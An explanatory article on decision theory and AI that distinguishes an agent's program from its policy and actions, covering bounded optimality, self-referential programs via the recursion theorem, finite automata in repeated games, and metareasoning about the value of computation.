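# Reasoning about an agent's program rather than only its actions

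## What is an agent's program, as distinct from its actions and its policy?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and acts: a person, a thermostat, a chess computer. A formal account of an agent can describe only what the agent does, or it can also describe the procedure that determines what the agent does. That procedure can be studied in its own right. It may be slow, run in two places at once, be readable by others, and change if the agent rewrites it. Most of the theory of rational choice describes only what the agent does. Work on the procedure has come from the study of reasoning under limits of time and memory, from the part of decision theory that deals with predictable agents, and from agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it could reason well about a world that contains it. All three are concerned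 with when a theorist needs to describe the procedure and what that description adds.

### Four levels of description

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian give definitions that distinguish an agent's program from its actions and its policy. Time is divided into steps, numbered from zero. At each step the agent receives one percept, which is whatever it observes at that instant, and produces one action.

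A *policy* is the complete rule that maps everything an agent may have observed to what it does next. Russell and Subramanian call it the agent function, a mapping f that takes the history of percepts up to time t and returns the action at time t. The function is abstract, a list of pairs that does not specify how to compute it. The environment consists of a set of states with a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the present state and the agent's action, and a filter that determines which part of the state reaches the agent as a percept. Together, the environment and the policy determine the whole history of the world.

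The *program* is the procedure that computes the policy, and the *architecture* is the machine that runs the program. Formally, an architecture M is a fixed interpreter. At each time step, it takes a program l, the current contents of memory and the latest percept, and returns new contents of memory and an action. It can carry out only a finite number of instructions per step. The policy that l implements on M, which Russell and Subramanian write as Agent(l, M), gives the action that M returns when running l for every possible history of percepts. A program and an architecture together determine a policy, but different programs can implement the same policy.

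Under these definitions, a program that is still computing outputs a null action, which counts as an output. A program that finds the right chess move after five steps therefore has a different policy from one that finds the same move after fifty. It also follows that a given machine M cannot implement some policies. Russell and Subramanian call a policy feasible for M if some program on M implements it. A function is computable if some program eventually returns its value, whereas feasibility requires the value at the right time, so far fewer policies are feasible than computable.

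### Twenty lamps

Suppose an agent watches twenty lamps in turn, each on or off. A bell rings after the twentieth, and the agent must say whether an even number were on. The correct policy is to stay silent until the bell and then answer correctly.

One program for this task uses a table. It records the lamps as a string of twenty binary digits, and at the bell it finds the row for that string and outputs the answer in that row. Twenty lamps can be on or off in 2^20 ways, so the table has 1,048,576 rows. Another program stores a single bit, which starts at "even", flips whenever a lamp is on, and gives the answer at the bell.

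The two programs have the same policy but little else in common. The answers in the table take up 131,072 bytes even at one bit each, while the tally needs a few lines of code and one bit of working memory. Their speeds depend on the architecture. On a machine that can jump straight to a numbered row, both programs answer immediately. On a machine that must go through the rows from the top, a thousand per time step, the table program may answer more than a thousand steps after the bell. It outputs null actions until then, so the two policies are no longer the same. Whether two programs have the same policy therefore always depends on the architecture, and the comparison ignores timing differences shorter than one time step.

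Now suppose someone adds a twenty-first lamp. The tally flips or stays the same, and its answer is correct. The table has no row for a string of twenty-one digits, so the program that uses it either halts with an error or ignores the last lamp, depending on how the programmer wrote the lookup. To repair it, the programmer must double the table to 2,097,152 rows. If a policy covers every conceivable history of percepts, the two programs had different policies all along, but those policies agree over the histories that can occur with twenty lamps. A person can work out from the program what the agent will do with one more lamp, but not from the policy over those histories, even if they know every entry.

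There are infinitely many other candidates. As Hadzilacos (2025) points out in *Recursion Theorem*, one can add any number of useless states to a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a program) without changing what it does.

### Why decision theory usually leaves the program out

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty tells an agent to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets the theory out in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are what the agent can do, states are things outside its control that affect the result, and outcomes are what it ultimately cares about. A utility U(o) measures how much the agent prefers outcome o. The expected utility of an act A is then

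EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. Take a walker who thinks rain 60 per cent likely. With an umbrella she ends up dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which has utility 5. Without it she gets wet (utility 0) or walks dry and free (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5, leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and she should take it. The distances between the utilities matter as well as their order: with 4, 2 and 8 in place of 5, 0 and 10 the outcomes keep their ranking, yet leaving the umbrella wins by 4.4 to 4.

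The theory ranks acts, and the ranking does not depend on how the walker arrives at the figures 5 and 4 or how long she takes. In the lamp game, one of the two answers has the higher utility. The table and the tally both produce that answer, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer either program.

Ignoring the program is often harmless, as Russell and Subramanian's definitions show. They score a policy by the utility of the history it produces, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and they score a program by the policy it implements: V(l, M, E) = V(Agent(l, M), E). Two programs that implement the same policy therefore always get the same score. Russell and Subramanian also see merit in starting from behaviour, because it allows for systems that do the right thing without planning or reasoning. The program can safely be ignored as long as the agent can adopt any policy without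 using resources to do so and the world responds only to the agent's actions.

Decision theorists usually assume that an agent can follow any policy, however much computation it requires. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, call this assumption logical omniscience: the agent can carry out every relevant computation and knows the truth of every relevant mathematical claim. Their example is a choice between a sure payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10^100-th binary digit of π. An omniscient agent works out the digit, then takes the bet if it is 1 and the sure payoff if it is 0. Calculating that digit is probably beyond any real computer, so a sensible person would treat it like a coin toss, value the bet at 0.5, and take the 0.6. The standard theory doesn't allow that reasoning, because the digit is a matter of logic and an omniscient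 agent cannot be unsure of it. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, raised this problem against his own postulates, and the philosopher Ian Hacking later discussed it. Savage objected that a person who complied fully with the postulates would have to compute the digit even if the computation cost more than the prize.

One remedy is to have the agent choose a program instead of an act. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011), the decision-maker picks a Turing machine, and utility depends on both the machine's output and a penalty for its complexity, which may mean running time, memory or program length. In the main example, the decision-maker must say whether a number below 2^40 is prime, or pass. A correct answer is worth 10, a pass is worth 1, and a machine that runs for more than 2^20 steps loses 10. A slow machine that answers correctly therefore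 nets 0, less than a machine that passes at once. An omniscient agent would never pass. To model the decision-maker's uncertainty, Halpern and Pass have to include "impossible" states of the world, in which a composite number counts as prime, because otherwise the decision-maker could not be in doubt.

The other condition fails when payoffs depend on the program itself. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer with two options. The first pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this very problem, chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. If a deterministic, omniscient agent chooses the first option, the second was worth 1 and the agent should have chosen that. If it chooses the second, that option is worth 0 and it should have chosen the first. No agent can comply with the standard theory here. In the umbrella problem, the walker can choose either act whatever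 the weather. Here, a full description of the state includes what the agent's program does, so it rules out one of the options. Oesterheld and colleagues grant that the offer is extreme and unrealistic, but the same features arise whenever two rational agents reason about each other.

### How a program can contain its own source code

To reason about such an offer, an agent must be able to refer to its own program. It is not obvious that it can, because a text that contained a complete copy of itself and anything else would have to be longer than itself.

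A program can avoid this problem by containing instructions for producing its text instead of a copy of the text. Programmers call a program that takes no input and prints its own source code a quine, after the logician Willard Van Orman Quine. Anyone who follows this English version will write out the same instruction: *Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

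Hadzilacos builds the same thing out of Turing machines. For any text there is a simple machine that writes it, but the one that writes the code of a machine M is a different machine from M, so this alone does not produce a quine. He therefore defines a machine B, which takes the code of any machine M and outputs the code of the machine "write the code of M, then run M on it". Let Q be the machine that writes the code of B and then runs B on it. When Q runs B on the code of B, B outputs the code of "write the code of B, then run B on it", which is the code of Q itself.

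Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 shows that a program can use its own code in any computation, not just print it. Suppose T is any program that takes two inputs, the code of some program and an ordinary input x. Then there is a one-input program R that, given x, returns exactly what T returns when given R's code and x. In effect, a programmer can always write the line "fetch my own source code" and use the result. For example, suppose T returns 1 if x is 0, and otherwise runs the program it has received on x − 1 and multiplies the result by x. Then R computes factorials by calling itself.

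*Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) gives the proof in one line. Let f(p, x) stand for what T does, and let S(p, q) be the code of program p with q built in as its first input. Let e be the code of the program that computes f(S(t, t), x) on inputs t and x, and let z be S(e, e). Running z on x means running e on inputs e and x, which gives f(S(e, e), x) = f(z, x). So z computes f with its own code as the first input.

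In the theory of agents, T can be a decision procedure that takes a program's code and an observation, works out what would follow from each output the program might give, and returns the best output. The theorem guarantees that some agent applies this procedure to its own code. The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the same device when it describes an agent and a universe whose source codes refer to each other.

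However, having its own code does not guarantee that R can predict its own output. If R runs its code on its current input, that run starts another run, and so on without end. R cannot rely on a general-purpose predictor either. Hadzilacos supposes that some machine D could decide, for every program and every input, whether the program accepts the input. One could then write a program that fetches its own code, runs D on it and does the opposite of what D predicts. D would be wrong about that program, so no such D exists. The adversarial offer has the same structure, with payoffs added.

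### Where leaving the program out may fail

When thinking takes time, the program that does best on a given machine, which Russell and Subramanian call the bounded-optimal one, may not look for the best act. When copies of an agent's program run elsewhere, or a predictor has already worked out its output, the state of the world is no longer independent of the choice. Players who can read each other's source code can respond to how the other decides as well as to what the other does. An agent that can rewrite itself or build another agent has to choose a program. An embedded agent is computed by part of the world it reasons about, so its model of the world has to fit inside the agent and also include the agent's program. An observer who has only behaviour to go on cannot distinguish the table from the tally with twenty lamps, though many people would hesitate to call a table an agent.

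## Why choose the best program when thinking takes time?

When thinking takes time, an agent that always searches for the best act can do worse than one that settles early for a good act. A theorist then has to decide whether to optimize the act, the thinking that leads to it, or the program that does the thinking. Russell and Subramanian compare four standards of rationality and choose the one that applies to programs, because programs generate both the acts and the thinking, and designers control only programs.

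### Four standards of rationality

*Perfect rationality*, the standard of classical decision theory, requires an agent to take the act with the highest expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed so far. No physical agent can calculate fast enough to meet this standard, except in trivial environments.

*Calculative rationality* only requires the agent to eventually output the act that was best when it began to think. Russell and Subramanian (1995) describe this as the standard that AI researchers studied. A chess program can meet it by always choosing the right move, even if it takes 10^50 times too long.

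An agent with *metalevel rationality* makes each decision by carrying out the computations and subsequent act that together give the best result, taking into account the time the computations take. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality in 1971. But selecting the computations is often a harder problem than the original decision. A chess player with one minute left should examine only the lines of play that will lead to the best move, but finding those lines takes much of the analysis that the player has no time for. Programmers limit the search with simple rules that work well in practice but aren't guaranteed to be the best.

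*Bounded optimality* applies to an agent's program. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better on average over the environments it may face. Such a program may still play weak moves in some positions and waste time in others. If the agent makes only one decision in one situation, bounded optimality and metalevel rationality coincide. They differ when the same program has to handle many situations, because a way of thinking that works poorly in one of them can still be part of the best program. Philosophers made a similar shift from judging individual acts by their consequences to judging general rules, though for reasons unrelated to computing time.

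### The best program a machine can run

With Agent(l, M) again for the policy that program l implements on machine M, the feasible policies are

Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that runs on M}.

Among all policies, a perfectly rational agent has the one, f_opt, with the highest average utility V(f, E) over the environments E that it may face. A bounded-optimal agent has the program whose policy scores highest:

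l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), where l ranges over the programs that M can run.

In Russell and Subramanian's chess example, the environments are tournament games against human grandmasters and M is an ordinary 1990s personal computer. The policy f_opt earns the highest expected score that any sequence of moves could achieve. They claim that no program on this machine can play that way, so f_opt lies outside Feasible(M). One could write a program that searches every line to the end of the game before picking the best move, but it would still be searching after it had lost on time, so its policy is not f_opt.

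The program l_opt must exist. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but the number is finite, so at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

A program's score depends only on its policy, so one could equally define bounded optimality as having the best policy in Feasible(M). The program and the machine matter because they determine which policies are in that set. Someone who knows only the environment and the utilities can work out f_opt, at least in principle, but not what a given machine should do.

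### Three procedures and a clock

Russell and Subramanian solve the problem completely for a simple kind of agent. It has several decision procedures, each of which runs for a fixed time and then recommends an act of known expected quality. A program is an ordered list of these procedures. The agent runs through the list and, when time is up or the list ends, takes the act recommended by the best procedure it has completed. In their example, a quick procedure has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, a medium one 0.5 and 5 seconds, and a slow one 0.7 and 7 seconds. The table gives the scores of five programs under three kinds of time pressure, where having no answer when time runs out scores 0.

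| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Cost of 0.05 per second | Deadline equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Quick, medium, slow | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |

With a known deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time, here the medium one. With a constant penalty per second, it runs the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty, here the slow one. In both cases, running more than one procedure only wastes time.

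When the deadline is uncertain, a list of procedures can be worth having if a signal tells the agent when time is up. Suppose the agent runs all three procedures in order. The quick one finishes at second 2, and the deadline comes later than that with probability 0.8, so it contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The medium one finishes at second 7 and improves the answer by 0.3. The deadline comes later than that with probability 0.3, so this adds 0.09. The slow one would finish at second 14, after every possible deadline, and adds nothing. The total is 0.25, the same as for the medium procedure alone, because the gain from having a fallback if the deadline comes between seconds 2 and 5 equals the loss from delaying the better answer from second 5 to second 7.

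If the quick procedure took one second instead of two, the list would score 0.30 and beat any procedure run alone. But an agent that knew the deadline would never run both procedures. It would skip the medium one if it had 3 seconds and the quick one if it had 8. The best program therefore does thinking that is not the best for any single occasion, which is the practical difference between bounded optimality and metalevel rationality.

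Russell and Subramanian prove that some optimal list has its procedures in increasing order of both quality and running time. They also prove that adding a better procedure at the end never lowers the score, because the agent can still use the earlier answer. For n procedures with a total running time of L, their algorithm builds the best list step by step, as in the sum above. For each procedure and finishing time, it records the best score of any list that ends with that procedure at that time. The work grows in proportion to n²L for any distribution of deadlines, and to n² if the deadline is exponentially distributed or spread evenly over a period longer than L.

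### Sorting the mail

To see how much an optimal list could gain in practice, Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads zip codes and sends letters to bins. If the machine has not read a letter's code by the time the next letter arrives, it sends the unread letter to a reject bin. An actual sorter of the time used a single neural network on a chip, but the simulation had forty networks available, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that runs for t seconds reads the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59 per cent after one second and 93 per cent after three.

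They compared the bounded-optimal list with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which pick the network that finishes before the next letter in 50 or 90 per cent of cases. The list and the best single network both did best at about six letters a minute, where the list had an advantage of about 7 per cent on the same hardware. The 50 per cent rule did as well as the best single network when letters came very fast, but far worse when they came more than five seconds apart on average. The 90 per cent rule did badly when letters came fast and caught up when they came more slowly. In another run, the average gap between letters stayed at 20 seconds while arrivals became increasingly irregular. This hardly affected the optimal list, and its lead over the best single network grew.

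The 7 per cent figure depends on an assumed accuracy curve rather than a measured one. The result for irregular arrivals is easier to generalise, because a machine that already has a rough answer loses less when the deadline comes early.

### One program for every deadline

A program that is optimal on one machine and for one pattern of deadlines may stop being so after a small change to either. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, modelled on the way computer scientists compare algorithms while ignoring constant factors. Let V*(l, M, n) be the worst score of program l on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Program l meets the standard if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival l′ and every n above n₀,

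V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n),

where kM is the machine M made k times faster, or given k times as much memory. In other words, the program needs only a better machine by some fixed factor to match any rival in hard cases. An algorithm that is optimal in the usual sense of complexity theory is a special case.

Some programs, called *universal*, meet this standard whatever the time pressure. A programmer can build one by running a sequence of programs suited to deadlines of one time unit, two, four, eight, and so on. With the three procedures above and a unit of one second, the sequence is nothing, quick, quick, slow. The repetition wastes time, but because the deadlines double, all the stages up to the one needed take less than four times as long as a program built for the actual deadline. A machine four times faster therefore makes up for the waste.

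On the faster machine, the universal program produces an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline can fall anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds, it scores about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. Most of that gain comes from the faster hardware. A program built for this pattern of deadlines would score about 0.58 on the fast machine, so not knowing the pattern lowers the score by about 0.03. The universal program still has to be told when to stop. A signal at the deadline is enough, but if every second of computing lowers the score, someone has to tell the program what quality of answer to stop at.

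### Finite automata in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists also moved from choosing actions to choosing programs, but they limited memory instead of speed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2021) gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. If players without limits repeat this game a known number of times, they defect in every round in every equilibrium. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there. A threat to punish in the last round therefore can't deter defection in the round before, and the same argument applies to each earlier round.

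A finite automaton is a program with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and a rule determines the next state from the current state and the other player's move. "Tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs two states. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* restates a theorem he published in 1985. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players' automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, then some equilibrium gives each player a payoff within 1/k of the cooperative payoff. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis published a stronger result in 1994, which Neyman generalises. Near-cooperative payoffs are possible as long as the smaller automaton's number of states keeps growing with T, but more slowly than any exponential function of T. If both automata may be exponentially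 large, the limit no longer restricts either player and mutual defection returns.

These bounds allow automata with many more states than there are rounds, so a player seems able to count to the last round and defect there. Rubinstein explains that the players make a long string of set moves, a "password to heaven", before they cooperate. Following the string uses up states that a player would need to identify the point near the end at which defecting would benefit it. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (*Theory and Decision*, 2010) reports a similar equilibrium, with cooperation in almost all rounds, between a finite automaton and another kind of bounded machine, a perceptron (a simple artificial neuron).

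Russell and Subramanian regard Neyman's theorem as essentially a result about bounded optimality. An important difference from the single-agent case is that two players can gain from having fewer programs to choose from, because each player's limits change which strategies the other must guard against. A single agent in a fixed environment never gains this way, since removing programs cannot improve the best one available.

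Limits on memory do not always favour cooperation. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a game without a last round, in which players may use automata of any finite size but prefer fewer states when the average payoff is the same. Suppose both players use the "grim" automaton, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Neither automaton ever enters its punishment state, so each player can drop that state without lowering the average payoff. But an automaton without the punishment state cooperates whatever happens, so the other player can exploit it. Rubinstein required that neither player would want to change automata at any stage of the game. Under that condition constant cooperation is impossible, and the players either defect throughout or take turns exploiting each other, for example with an average payoff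 of 2 each.

Whether bounded players cooperate depends on whether memory is limited or costly, and on when they can change machines. If players choose their machines once, at the start, they can cooperate after all from the second round on by both defecting in the first. Defecting in the first round uses the punishment state, so neither player can drop it. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) shows that when memory is costly and players may choose among machines at random, every feasible payoff that is no worse than what a player can guarantee alone can again occur in equilibrium.

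Even here, the number of states can be worked out from the policy without describing the program, as long as players use the smallest automaton available. Neyman shows that the smallest automaton for a strategy has exactly as many states as the strategy has different continuations after the histories consistent with it. The program would matter in its own right if two programs with the same policy had different complexity penalties, as they can in Halpern and Pass's model.

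### People as bounded-optimal agents

Psychologists have applied the same definition to people. In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) ask which program would do best in a given environment, with a given utility function, on a machine with a person's limits of perception, memory and movement. If people do what that program does, they are making the best use of their limited abilities, even when an unlimited agent would do better.

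Signal detection theory is an early case. An observer has to report whether a faint signal was present, and noise in the senses makes some errors unavoidable. The noise is part of the machine, and the program is a single number, the threshold above which the observer answers yes. Given the payoffs for right and wrong answers of each kind, one threshold is best. An observer who uses it still makes mistakes, but nobody with equally noisy senses could do better.

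Lewis and colleagues include the limits of the mind in the definition of what is rational. They contrast this with the usual practice in cognitive science, where a theorist first works out ideal behaviour and then attributes any departure from it to those limits. They also distinguish the environment in which a person is tested from the one to which the person has adapted. The psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler argued, for instance, that forgetting is optimal in daily life, where the chance of needing a piece of information falls as time passes, even though it may look like a defect in a memory test.

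Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a related approach, resource-rational analysis, in a 2020 article. According to Fleig-Goldstein's *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (2026), its driving assumption is that the mind makes nearly optimal use of limited resources. Such assumptions are controversial. Matt Jones and Bradley Love, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, and others have criticised claims that the mind is optimal, and many researchers who model the mind with probability theory now offer their models only as descriptions. One danger is that a theorist who can choose the machine, the environment and the utilities after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

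Fleig-Goldstein defends optimality claims as a way of gathering evidence, and compares this method with the study of gravity after Newton. A researcher works out what an agent with the known limits would do, and looks for systematic differences from what people do. These differences point to a limit missing from the model. The researcher adds it, makes new predictions, finds smaller or different discrepancies, and repeats the process. This answers the critics only if each new limit also has to fit other tasks, because if every experiment gets its own limit, calling the behaviour optimal adds nothing to a description of it.

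### Does the hard problem only pass to the designer?

Bounded optimality requires the designer, rather than the agent, to do the optimizing, and the designer has limits too. If choosing the best computation for one chess move is too hard, choosing the best of 2^67,108,864 programs looks far harder.

This is largely right as a point about construction. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve once designers consider a large space of programs. Even arranging a list of known procedures can be hard. They cite John Binder's proof that an algorithm needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case if it can only look up the deadline distribution one value at a time. The n²L method does not contradict this, because L can be enormous when running times are long or finely measured.

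However, the designer has an advantage over an agent that selects its own computations while it decides. The designer does the work once, before time starts to count, and the agent benefits in every later episode. For the mail sorter's forty networks, the n²L method takes on the order of 1.3 million steps, while an exhaustive search would have to check more than a trillion lists ordered by quality. After that, the sorter spends no time choosing what to compute.

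The designer can also settle for an approximate optimum. Rounding the running times makes it possible to find, in a reasonable time, a list of procedures as close to the best as one likes. The designer can also learn the procedures from examples. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each learned procedure is within ε of the best procedure with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within ε′ of the true value, then the finished program scores within ε + 2ε′ of the optimum. With a finite set of examples, these conditions and the resulting guarantee hold only with high probability.

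The objection also rests on a confusion between defining the best program and finding it. Bounded optimality specifies which program is best for a machine, and that program is well defined even if nobody can find it. Similarly, in psychology, Lewis and colleagues use the optimisation as a theorist's tool and do not assume that the person being studied carries it out. Perfect rationality is also well defined, but no program can meet it, so a designer who falls short cannot tell how much of the gap a better program could close.

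Choosing the best program in advance assumes that the designer knows the environments and how likely each one is. If these change after the design is finished, the agent has to adapt. Russell and Subramanian note that an agent whose program is too small to settle on one stable design would have to plan for a shorter period and rewrite itself as it became obsolete. The agent would then have to do part of the optimisation itself, in real time.

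## How can an agent decide what to think about?

An agent that does part of the optimising while it runs needs a way to decide which computations are worth their time. Computer scientists call this *metareasoning*, which means reasoning about what to think about next and when to stop and act. A chess player does this when she abandons a line of play after two moves because nothing further along it could change her choice. Her opponent may play equally good moves but divide his time differently. A theory of metareasoning therefore has to describe the program as well as the moves.

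### Reasoning as a kind of action

In 1968 Good suggested that a chess program could choose what to analyze next by how much the analysis was likely to improve its move, on average. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, credit J. E. Matheson with reaching the same idea that year by extending the theory of the value of information. Good later called the ideal behind his suggestion "type II rationality". Russell and Subramanian describe his simple procedure for approximating it in chess as nearly practical but far from optimal.

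A program needs some access to its own reasoning before it can direct that reasoning. Doyle's MIT doctoral thesis, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (1980), describes a program that decides whether to draw an inference just as it decides whether to take any other action. Doyle argues that facts offer little guidance about what to infer from them, and that a program trying to reach a particular conclusion from facts alone faces a hopelessly large search. His program therefore also holds facts about how other facts should be used in its reasoning. It describes its own beliefs, desires, intentions, skills and inferences in a single language, so it can reason about all of them in the same way, and it makes decisions by weighing arguments for and against. Doyle accepts that this self-description takes unusually large amounts of time and memory.

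### What one more computation is worth

The value of a computation depends on the chance that it will change the agent's choice for the better. Let μ_i be the utility that the agent now expects from option i, and μ_i′ the utility it will expect after a computation C, which costs c. If the agent must act straight after C, the *value of computation* is

VOC(C) = E[max μ_i′] − max μ_i − c,

where each maximum runs over the options and E averages over the possible results of C. Often C bears on a single option that doesn't currently look best. For that case Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper first published in 1990, writes the gain before costs as

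∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, for x from α to infinity,

where α is the expected utility of the current favourite and p(x) is the probability density of the other option's new estimate. Results below α add nothing, because the agent would keep its favourite anyway. A computation that cannot change the choice is therefore worth less than nothing once the agent has paid for it, however much the agent would learn.

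Suppose an agent is choosing between two options. One is worth 0.5 for certain. The other is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the agent considers every probability of success from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent can run simulated trials of the uncertain option, each of which succeeds with the same unknown probability as the option itself. In this model, which Hay and colleagues use, the agent's estimate of that probability after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

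Before any trial the estimate is 1/2, so both options look equally good and the agent can expect 1/2. The first trial is as likely to succeed as to fail. A success raises the estimate to 2/3, and the agent takes the uncertain option. A failure lowers it to 1/3, and the agent takes the certain one. On average it can now expect

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12.

The gain is 1/12, so the trial is worth running if running it loses less than that. Unlimited trials with no such loss would reveal the true probability and raise the expected value to 5/8, a gain of 1/8. The first trial therefore provides two-thirds of the maximum gain from trials here.

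*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) uses one-step values of this kind to control a program that plays Othello. The program repeatedly performs the computation with the highest net value, and makes its move when no computation has a positive net value. Russell refined the method so that the program could examine a single reply to a move instead of all replies at once. He then played it against alpha-beta search, the standard method, which examines every line of play to a fixed depth except those it can prove irrelevant. When alpha-beta searched six moves deep, Russell's program won six of eight games and examined 76,371 positions, while alpha-beta examined 4,640,323.

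Eight games are weak evidence of which program was stronger, but a sixty-to-one ratio in positions examined is hard to attribute to luck. The count excludes the time the program spent choosing which positions to examine, and Russell says his formula is not easy to evaluate during play. To reduce that time, he calculated many of the necessary quantities beforehand and stored them in tables.

### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

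Russell and Wefald showed that the one-step assumption fails in general, and the example above shows how. After one success, the uncertain option's value is 2/3. A second success would raise it to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2, equal to the certain option. No single trial can make switching worthwhile, so an agent that looks only one step ahead stops running trials.

Two failures in a row, however, would lower the estimate to 2/5, and the agent would then gain 1/10 by switching to the certain option. The probability of two failures is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so planning up to two more trials has an expected gain of 1/60. The agent needs the second trial only if the first fails, so it runs 4/3 trials on average. The plan is therefore worthwhile if each trial reduces utility by less than 1/80. If each trial reduces it by 0.01, the one-step agent stops when it should continue.

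Hay and colleagues treat the whole course of deliberation as one decision problem, a *metalevel decision process*. Its states are the possible records of results so far, which in the example are the numbers of successes and failures. In each state the agent can run one of the available computations or stop. A computation gives a reward of −c and leads to a new state, with probabilities that follow from the agent's current beliefs. Stopping ends the process and gives a reward of max μ_i, the expected utility of the best option. An optimal metalevel policy maximises the expected total reward. Russell and Wefald likewise define the full value of a computation to include what the agent gains by continuing optimally afterwards, less the deductions for any further computations.

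The one-step rule can stop too early but never too late. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it recommends a computation, an optimal policy computes too. They also prove that if the certain option is worth λ and each trial costs c, an optimal policy runs at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 trials. With λ = 0.5, the limit is 22 trials when c = 0.01 and zero when c = 1/12. At the higher cost, even an agent that looks any number of steps ahead would not run the first trial.

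Deliberation does not always have such a limit. Suppose the agent knows that the uncertain option succeeds with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and thinks both equally likely. After one successful trial and one failed trial, the agent is back to its original beliefs. If a trial was worth running at the start, it is worth running again, because the agent cannot recover what it has already spent. A perfectly rational agent can therefore spend more on a decision than the decision was worth. But it will stop with probability one, and the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation.

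An agent also cannot rely on a fixed ranking of which options most deserve thought, because the ranking can depend on what else is available. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances. The agent can learn the value of either, but doing so lowers its final utility by 0.2. If the only other option is very bad, the agent should investigate A. Learning B's value would not change its choice, because even 0.25 beats A's average of 0. But if a third option is worth 1 for certain, the agent should investigate B first. It can take the third option if B turns out to be worth 0.25, and B could beat that option by 0.75, while A could beat it by only 0.5.

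### Simulated trials are not slot machines

Many programs that play Go chose which moves to simulate with a method from the theory of *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines can learn about each one only by playing it, and loses money on poor ones. Hay and colleagues argue that this is the wrong model for thinking. Simulating a game takes the same amount of computation whether the move is good or bad, so a program modelled on the gambler avoids unpromising moves too much. The theory also doesn't address when to stop, because it assumes the gambler plays forever.

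One experiment compared policies for choosing computations on random problems with 25 options of unknown probability. The "blinkered" policy looks any number of steps ahead but considers computations on only one option at a time. Over 1,000 trials at a wide range of sampling costs, it lost much less than the other policies, counting both bad final choices and the cost of sampling. The policy that looks only one step ahead stopped improving as the cost of sampling fell, because it soon reached a point where no single sample could change its choice. The standard bandit method did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good stopping rule.

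A modified version of the Go program Pachi, tested on a nine-by-nine board, used a new rule to choose which possible next moves to simulate. It stopped early when further simulation seemed to be worth too little, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 per cent of its games against the bandit version. The advantage was smaller with very few simulations, because stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, because the saved simulations added little. Someone had to set the stopping threshold through a calibration experiment before the program could use the rule.

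### Deciding how to decide

Choosing what to compute also takes computation. For the problems with 25 options, the computation needed to find the blinkered policy grows with the square of 1/c, where c is the penalty for each sample. The smaller the penalty, the more work it takes to decide exactly which samples to take. Hay and colleagues recommend that effort for expensive simulations or critical decisions. An agent with little time might first check whether the effort is worthwhile, but that check also takes time.

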